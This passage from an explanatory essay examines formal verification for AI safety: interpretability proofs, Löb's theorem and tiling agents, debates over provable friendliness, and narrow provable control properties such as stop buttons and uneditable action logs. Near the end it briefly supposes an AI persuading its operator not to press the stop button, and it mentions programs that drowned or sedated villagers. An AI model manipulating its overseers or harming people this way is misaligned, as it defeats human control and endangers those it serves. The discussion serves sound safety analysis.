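Gross and colleagues had written their proofs by hand for one task. The 2026 study shows how to build such proofs automatically from a dictionary of features that covers every layer of a network. On a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the method gave a useful guarantee for a single layer of neurons, but none for the whole model. Much of the error arises when more than one feature affects the same neuron. In an ordinary dictionary, the strongest feature supplied about 30% of what reached a neuron. The researchers raised this to 60%,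 with almost no downside, by changing how they trained the dictionary.

Other researchers use general-purpose verifiers, like those that check driving networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one to deal with the misleading circuits that were a problem for Drori. They run the circuit and the full network side by side and use the verifier to bound how far apart their outputs can get. The resulting circuits provably agree with the network throughout a region of inputs. In their tests, tiny changes to the input were enough to break the agreement for circuits found by the usual sampling methods. Their networks were standard image models that researchers use to test verifiers.

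Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proved limits on how much a layer of GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, can differ from the readable network that researchers use to interpret it. Retraining the readable network with verification in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90%. They also verified readable networks for single layers of larger models, including a model with about a billion weights.

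The researchers could not verify a whole language model. One way would be to verify each layer separately and connect the proofs, but each layer's proof must cover every output the previous layer can produce. In the middle of GPT-2, the range of inputs covered was about five times too small. Researchers can now prove narrow facts about parts of models with a billion weights, but they can prove useful guarantees about everything a network does, based on understanding how it works, only for toy networks. The facts they have proved about language models concern how accurate an interpretation is, not whether the model is safe.

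### An AI that has to trust its successor

A proof about an AI applies to the version that was verified. Yudkowsky wanted a proof that an AI's goals would survive every one of perhaps a billion rewrites. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff described a basic obstacle to such a proof. They called systems that can approve successors of the same design *tiling agents*, because the successors can follow one another indefinitely, like identical tiles on a floor.

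In simplified form, their agent takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, for the same reason that Deep Blue's programmers could not list its moves. It needs a general argument, such as this:

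1. The successor will act only if it has a proof from T that the action is safe.
2. Anything that T proves is true.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent has to prove the second step from T, but Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible if T is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic. By *Löb's theorem*, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T already proves S.

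To see why, suppose that T does prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S. Logicians have a standard method for constructing a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if T proves L, then S is true". The argument then goes as follows:

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does, by checking the proof line by line. Combining this fact with L gives S. So if T proves L, T proves S.
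2. T can follow the reasoning in step 1. By the supposition, it can also go from "T proves S" to "S is true". So T proves "if T proves L, then S is true".
3. But this sentence is L, so T has proved L.
4. By step 1, T proves S.

The argument works whether or not S is true, so if T could prove that all its theorems are true, it would also prove "2 + 2 = 5".

The agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms. If T₁ is T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, an agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, but after ten generations the chain reaches T and stops. An AI that rewrote itself a billion times this way would have to start with a billion of these added axioms and would lose one with each rewrite.

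Researchers later found partial ways around the obstacle, but an agent that trusts its successor too easily has a different problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. This is the *procrastination paradox*. Any set of axioms that allows every version to reason this way can be used to prove that the button will be pressed, which is false.

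Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can, without contradiction, hold beliefs about its own probabilities that are accurate to within a tiny error. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It learns to trust its own later estimates, which is a form of the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for T. But the method is far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run and only to the system's beliefs, not its actions.

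Engineers could also keep the proof checker outside the AI and forbid the AI to change it. Each new version's proofs would have to pass the same checker, as in guaranteed safe AI. People would trust that the axioms are sound, as mathematicians already do, so the AI would not have to prove it. This avoids the obstacle as long as people control the checker. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the harder case of an AI that has to decide for itself whether to trust a new version.

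### Legg and Yudkowsky on proving friendliness

Shane Legg had questioned the aim in September 2006, in a blog post called "Unprovability of Friendly AI". According to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's summary of the debate in *Open Source AI*, Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions as it developed.

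Chess supports Yudkowsky's distinction. Deep Blue's programmers could in principle have proved that its search always picked the move with the best score, but not that it would beat Kasparov. The first proof is about the program's calculations, so it doesn't depend on how strong the opponent is.

Hibbard thought Yudkowsky's answer failed because an AI's intentions must exist in a physical machine. Without a proof of what will happen in the physical world, no one can prove that the machine will keep those intentions. If a cosmic ray changed the part of memory that stores the objective, the AI would have a different objective even if the mathematics was correct.

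He is right that this rules out an unconditional proof, but engineers rarely ask for one. The seL4 proof would also fail if a cosmic ray changed the kernel's memory, yet it is still very valuable to know that the kernel behaves correctly as long as the hardware does. Yudkowsky could aim for a theorem of the same form, that the AI never changes its objective if the hardware works as the model describes. Engineers could then use spare hardware and error-correcting memory to make that assumption more likely to hold.

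Such a theorem would still guarantee less than most people mean by friendliness. The program that opened the floodgates had a stable objective, but it drowned people because it wrongly believed the village was a simulation.

Hibbard suggested publishing the design so that many people could look for flaws. He added that even a proof of friendliness would need this scrutiny, because proposed proofs often contain errors that other readers find. Proof checkers have since made such errors less of a concern, but they can't establish whether people have proved the right thing.

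### Nobody has a specification of "safe"

Klein and colleagues do not claim that seL4 is secure for every purpose. They write that "secure" would first need a formal definition, which depends on what someone uses the kernel for. They could write the specification they verified because a kernel manages things its designers invented, such as blocks of memory and permissions. A general AI acts on people and their surroundings, which nobody designed.

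Even one rule about harm is hard to write. Suppose an AI decides when to send ambulances, and its specification forbids any action that raises anyone's risk of death. One trip would reduce a patient's risk from 30% to 10%, but driving fast would add one in ten million to the risk of each of 1,000 people along the route. The specification forbids this trip and every other trip like it.

The specification's author could instead require that no action increase the expected number of deaths. The ambulance trip prevents 0.2 expected deaths and causes 0.0001, so the AI could send the ambulance. But the new specification would also let an AI in a hospital kill one healthy person and use the organs to save two patients. The author could then add a rule about consent, which would need a definition of consent, and so on. Both specifications also rely on a world model to supply the probabilities.

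In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* to avoid writing the rules one at a time. Roughly, an AI should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought more clearly. This describes how someone might arrive at a specification, but nobody has expressed it in a form that a program could compute or a proof could refer to. It is also unclear whether people would agree.

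In a 1993 passage that MIRI quotes, John Fox argued for strong theories of design but also warned about their limits. He wrote that a formal guarantee is only as good as its author's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards of the system's use. He added that all systems are to some extent open, meaning that nobody can monitor everything around them that might matter.

### The braking rule on ice

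Everybody can accept the braking rule's specification, but Fox's warning also applies to it. On ice the brakes might manage only 2 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² that the proof assumes. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is then 100 m, not 40 m. The vehicle still starts braking only when the obstacle is 40 m away, so it hits the obstacle at more than 15 m/s. The proof is still correct, because it never applied to a vehicle on ice.

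Understanding the rule helps its engineers repair it. If they replace a in the formula with the lowest deceleration they expect, the same proof shows that the vehicle stops in time whenever the brakes achieve at least that deceleration. With a lowest value of 2 m/s², the vehicle starts braking 100 m from the obstacle and, on a dry road, stops 60 m short of it. Drivers might find this intolerable, so engineers would probably add a sensor that detects ice, and the proof would then assume that the sensor works.

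The vehicle could also measure its deceleration and detect that the assumption is false. If it detects this half a second after it starts to brake on ice, it will be about 30 m from the obstacle and need about 90 m to stop. Monitoring an assumption is useful only if it reveals a failure early enough for somebody to act.

### Narrower properties that people could prove

The seL4 team never had to understand the programs that run on their kernel, because they proved facts that hold whatever those programs do. Engineers could treat the learned part of a transparent AI in the same way. They would prove a property of the written parts for every possible world model, so it would remain true however much the AI learned. With a suitable design, and hardware that works as the model assumes, they could hope to prove that:

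- the stored objective changes only when an authorised person changes it
- of the actions the program considers, it always takes the one with the highest calculated score
- every decision ends within a fixed number of steps
- the system never spends more than a set amount in a day, or sends a motor a command outside fixed limits
- the AI can't alter other programs' data, and can communicate only through channels that its builders chose
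- the machine cuts power to its motors within a tenth of a second after an operator presses the stop button
- the system records each action, before carrying it out, in a log that it can't edit.

Engineers can state these properties exactly because each one refers to something they built, such as a region of memory or a switch. A trained network could also have several of these properties if engineers put it inside a written program that enforced them. The advantage of a transparent design is that engineers can find its objective and decision procedure, which the first two properties require.

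None of these properties depends on whether the AI's beliefs are true or its concepts are sound. An AI whose stop button provably works might still persuade the operator not to press it. The program that sedated a whole village to keep it safe from a flood could have had all of these properties.
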